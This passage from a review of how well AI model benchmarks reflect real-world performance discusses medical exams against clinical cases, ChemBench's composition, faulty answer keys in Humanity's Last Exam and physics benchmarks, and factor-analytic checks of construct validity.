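For most of these models, the answer to an exam question gives some indication of how the model will handle a similar patient, as the last two columns show. JSL MedLlama got 49% of cases right when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, and only about 18% when it had not. Alaa and colleagues instead compare the third column with the second, find little difference, and conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical decision. That comparison understates the link, because the second column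 already includes the cases in the third.

The models' ranking on the exam was almost unrelated to their ranking on the real cases, with a Spearman correlation of about −0.04. Llama 3, for example, came sixth of seven on the exam and first on the real cases. GPT-4 often gave no answer on real notes, which lowered its score for reasons other than a lack of medical knowledge, but excluding it raises the correlation only to about 0.1. Seven models are too few to establish that the true correlation is near zero, but these results are a reason not to assume it is high.

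Medical exams differ from clinical practice in several ways that could change how models rank. Real notes contain far more medical concepts than exam questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. Compared with the questions doctors face, a larger share of MedQA's questions are about diagnosis and a smaller share are about treatment. Alaa and colleagues also acknowledge that their matching of questions to patients was crude. A question about a drug's side effects could be paired with a patient who simply takes the drug.

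SciCustom's health benchmarks have only been compared with exam questions, so their agreement with the experts tells us about exams and not about patients.

### Doctors working with a model

A model that does well on written cases may not help the person using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for the others, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

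How people and models work together can change this result. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the doctor and the model each made a diagnosis, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors averaged 85% when the model gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%.

*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined the chat logs of two trials and found that no way of entering a case was associated with higher scores. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others pasted parts, wrote a summary or typed short queries. This result doesn't support the idea that doctors do badly because they leave out important details. The form of the model's reply may matter more. In a radiology study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models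 on diagnostic accuracy*, the benefit to doctors depended heavily on the format of the advice. Compared with doctors without advice, those who saw a standard reply did 5.0 points better and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses did 2.5 points better, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These results show that an exam score is a poor guide to how much a doctor will gain from using the model. They do not show that exams rank models wrongly, since a model with a higher score might still be the better assistant. The results also rest on written cases, which are tidier than real ones.

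### What ChemBench contains

ChemBench, which is used in SciCustom's evaluation, is not entirely expert-written. Mirza and colleagues produced 1,039 of its questions manually and 1,749 semi-automatically.

ChemBench's subjects are also very uneven in size. Runcie and colleagues count 2,634 questions, about 93% of them multiple-choice. The preferences of medicinal chemists account for 1,000 questions and toxicity and safety for 675, while technical chemistry has only 40. Their list omits analytical chemistry, whose 152 questions would bring the total to within two of the published 2,788. The two largest subjects make up 60% of the benchmark, so the overall score reflects them more than organic reactions. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing six other subjects separately.

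Runcie and colleagues also point to evidence that ChemBench separates reasoning models from other models poorly. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 score three points apart. Another team found no difference on a shortened ChemBench between o1 and two settings of o3-mini that allow different amounts of reasoning. Runcie and colleagues' own benchmark, ChemIQ, has 816 program-generated short-answer questions about organic molecules. Reasoning models at their highest settings scored 50% to 57% on it, and non-reasoning models scored 3% to 7%.

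Some researchers argue that multiple-choice questions let models eliminate wrong options instead of working out the answer. The mix of subjects could also make the benefit of reasoning look smaller. If reasoning makes no difference to the 1,000 preference questions, a three-point gain overall implies a gain of nearly five points on the rest.

ChemIQ's much larger gap also partly reflects how well models read SMILES and format their answers, and a model can fail at either even if it knows a lot of chemistry. The questions give molecules in SMILES, and GPT-4o counted the carbon atoms correctly in only 4% of them. DeepSeek R1's score rose from 24% to 50% when a program extracted its answers from badly formatted replies.

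ChemBench and ChemIQ probably measure different things, and a chemist has to decide which is closer to their own work. For a chemist who wants to predict reaction products, ChemIQ's 45 questions on that task are more relevant than multiple-choice questions about chemical facts. GPT-4o got 18% of the 45 right, while o3-mini rose from 36% to 56% as it reasoned for longer. A test that closely reproduced ChemBench's ranking could fail to show this difference. But ChemIQ would not be enough to choose a model for pericyclic reactions, because its nine reaction types do not include the Diels–Alder reaction.

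### Wrong keys in expert-written tests

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a good test of how well expertise prevents errors in answer keys. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions and competed for a share of $500,000. Its creators, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and with about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health.

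Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts reviewed each question, answer and worked solution, and the team had several models attempt each question eight times to find suspicious answer keys. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of experts then independently proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and a final reviewer chose or combined them, producing 1,143 corrected questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

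Some questions needed repairs only to the worked solution, so these figures do not mean that three quarters of the answer keys are wrong. Among the questions that failed the first check, 38.2% of the keys in biology and medicine were wrong and 58.6% were right. In chemistry, 67.3% were right. Chemistry questions more often had faulty notation, and one was impossible to solve because its molecular masses were inconsistent.

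Correcting the benchmark raised the scores of seven models by 7.8 to 11.5 points but left their order unchanged, except that it separated two models that had been tied. The order did change on the questions whose text or answer key the team had revised, where GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. A large benchmark can evidently contain many faulty questions and still rank models of differing strength in a stable order, but faulty questions are more likely to change the ranking on a small, specialised one.

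Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six benchmarks in their own specialities. They separated real mistakes by the models from faulty questions or keys and from correct answers that the scoring program had rejected. These are the average percentages of correct answers before and after the corrections:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
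|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |

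Specialists wrote the questions in the first three benchmarks, but faults were still common. In CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, the auditors repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one. On PHYBench, Gemini's 20-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol disappeared. The benchmark's scoring program had rejected many correct answers, including one that gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) instead of the equivalent √6*P*/18.

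The corrected scores are also biased, in favor of GPT-5.6-Sol. For HLE and the last three benchmarks, the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so a wrong key that the model happened to match would have stayed in. Removing a faulty question also helps GPT-5.6-Sol most, because any model that had been marked correct on it loses a point. On the HLE questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose entirely because of the removals. It had about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and 91 out of 116 after it.

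Using models to find suspicious answer keys is efficient but, like voting on keys, misses errors that the models share. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed the multiple-choice questions in four statistics exams that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among 25 questions in a high-school exam. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses statistical patterns in models' answers to decide which questions an expert should read first. One expert who followed these patterns found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

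### How benchmark builders defend their tests

The review by Bean and colleagues shows that benchmark builders rarely compare their tests with real use. The review used keywords, a language model and 29 expert reviewers to select 445 benchmarks from 46,114 conference papers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% came with a comparison to a more realistic setting.

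About half of the benchmarks came with some evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers accepted many kinds of evidence, including authors' suggestions that their design captured what users want. Two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the percentages are approximate.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

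- Define the ability, state what the test leaves out, and score its components separately.
- Control for side skills such as following a format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task, and check their quality.
- Document any reused data and compare results with the original test.
- Prepare for contamination.
- Use statistical methods to compare models.
- Analyse the models' errors.
- Justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

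Representative sampling is particularly hard for automatic generators. At least 27% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed relied to some extent on easily obtained data. They give the example of a mathematics exam that uses convenient numbers because students take it without a calculator. A model's scores on that exam do not predict how well it will handle larger numbers. A program that selects chemistry questions from old exams will reproduce similar choices, however well it sorts the questions by topic.

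### Separating a skill from general strength

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, presents a method for checking whether several tests measure the same specific skill or merely give larger models higher scores. It uses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems.

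1. **Adjust the scores for guessing.** If random guessing gives a score of *c*, the method replaces a score *b* with log((*b* − *c*)/(1 − *b*)), apart from constants for each task. On a four-option test, 62.5% becomes 0 and 85% becomes 1.39. This stretches the scale near its ends, where a point is harder to gain.
2. **Decide how many underlying abilities to look for.** These are called factors. The program compares patterns in the real scores with those in random data of the same size, and keeps only patterns stronger than chance would produce. Kearns settled on five.
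3. **Fit the model.** Each adjusted score is a weighted sum of the factors plus an error specific to the task. The weights, called loadings, say how much a task depends on each factor. Each factor in turn depends partly on the logarithm of the model's size.
4. **Inspect the loadings.** Tests of the same skill should load on the same factor, and tests of other skills should load on it less.
5. **Predict a task left out of the fit.** Kearns estimated the loadings for that task from the lowest 80% of scores and used them to predict the highest 20%.

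In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation, and Kearns interprets this factor as a proxy for model size. In the full method, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and each loaded on a recognisable group of tasks, such as those that require tracking several steps.

The dominant factor seems to have broken up mainly because of the score adjustment in the first step, not the addition of model size. A version with the adjusted scores but without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%.

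The predictions were promising but inconclusive. The new method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the best existing method, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and one task, on sequences of events, accounted for about 70% of the total improvement.

To apply this to a generated pericyclic test, we would need several organic chemistry tests, some written by experts and some generated, and tests of neighbouring subjects. The pericyclic test should share a factor with the organic chemistry tests and load on that factor more heavily than an anatomy test does. Some tests in each subject should use short answers, because otherwise a factor could reflect the multiple-choice format.

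The main obstacle is that too few models have been tested. SciCustom's evaluation used eleven generated and eleven expert benchmarks, and a factor analysis of these 22 tests would have to estimate 69 quantities from ten models, even with only two factors. An earlier factor analysis of 29 models failed the usual standards of fit. Researchers could run hundreds of open models on a generated test, but the results might not apply to the strongest closed models. Developers seldom publish the sizes of those closed models, though a score for general ability could replace size in the calculation.

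Even a clean result would only show that the tests share a skill. It would not show that chemists need it.

### What exam agreement is good enough for

There is still a good case for exam-style tests even if most of these criticisms are right. A generated test costs little, gives every model the same questions, and can be rerun as soon as a new model is released. Alaa and colleagues themselves expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate models, because few researchers can deploy a model in a working hospital. A user choosing among ten models cannot try them all properly and needs some way to shorten the list.

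A generated test that agrees imperfectly with another test is often still good enough for dropping clearly weak models or picking three or four for a closer trial. If two tests of ten models have normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.7, the best model on one will be among the top three on the other about 75% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. Users can also use a generated test to detect when an updated model does much worse than its predecessor.

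A shortlist based on a test can miss the best models when the test differs from the work. In the MedQA experiment, the top three models on the exam included neither of the top two on real cases, although the same model came last on both. A user would therefore do better to make a longer shortlist and include one or two models that rank lower on the test but are strong elsewhere.

Agreement with an exam is not good enough for choosing between two models whose scores differ by a few points, or for estimating how often a model will be wrong in use. It is even less suitable for deciding whether a model can work unsupervised.

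### Predicting results on real work

Some newer tests are closer to clinical practice than exams are. *MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) uses medical ontologies to generate statements about real hospital patients. The model must decide whether each statement is medically true and whether the patient's record supports it. For example, one statement names a suitable drug for acid reflux, but the record shows the patient takes omeprazole, which belongs to a different class. A model that calls the statement supported has invented part of the patient's history. A test of medical facts alone would miss that error, though classifying statements still falls short of treating patients.

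A stronger check is whether a benchmark predicts how well models do work that people need done. A chemistry group could test this for pericyclic reactions using its own unpublished notebooks. The group would first record how the generated test ranks the models. It would then give each model the starting materials and conditions of past reactions and ask which product formed. Chemists would score the answers against the recorded products without knowing which model wrote each answer.

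The trial should include some models that the benchmark ranked low, because testing only the shortlisted models cannot show whether the shortlist missed a good one. It should also check whether the generated test predicts the trial results better than a general science benchmark does.

If two models differ by ten percentage points and get different results on 20% of the reactions, a trial with about 150 reactions would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For a research group, the harder part may be finding that many reactions with reliably identified products.

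In medicine, privacy rules make it hard to share the records such a trial needs. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run the comparisons themselves and publish only how well each benchmark predicted performance on their own patients. The results could show that a benchmark is valid for one hospital but not for another, which a hospital would want to know when choosing a model.
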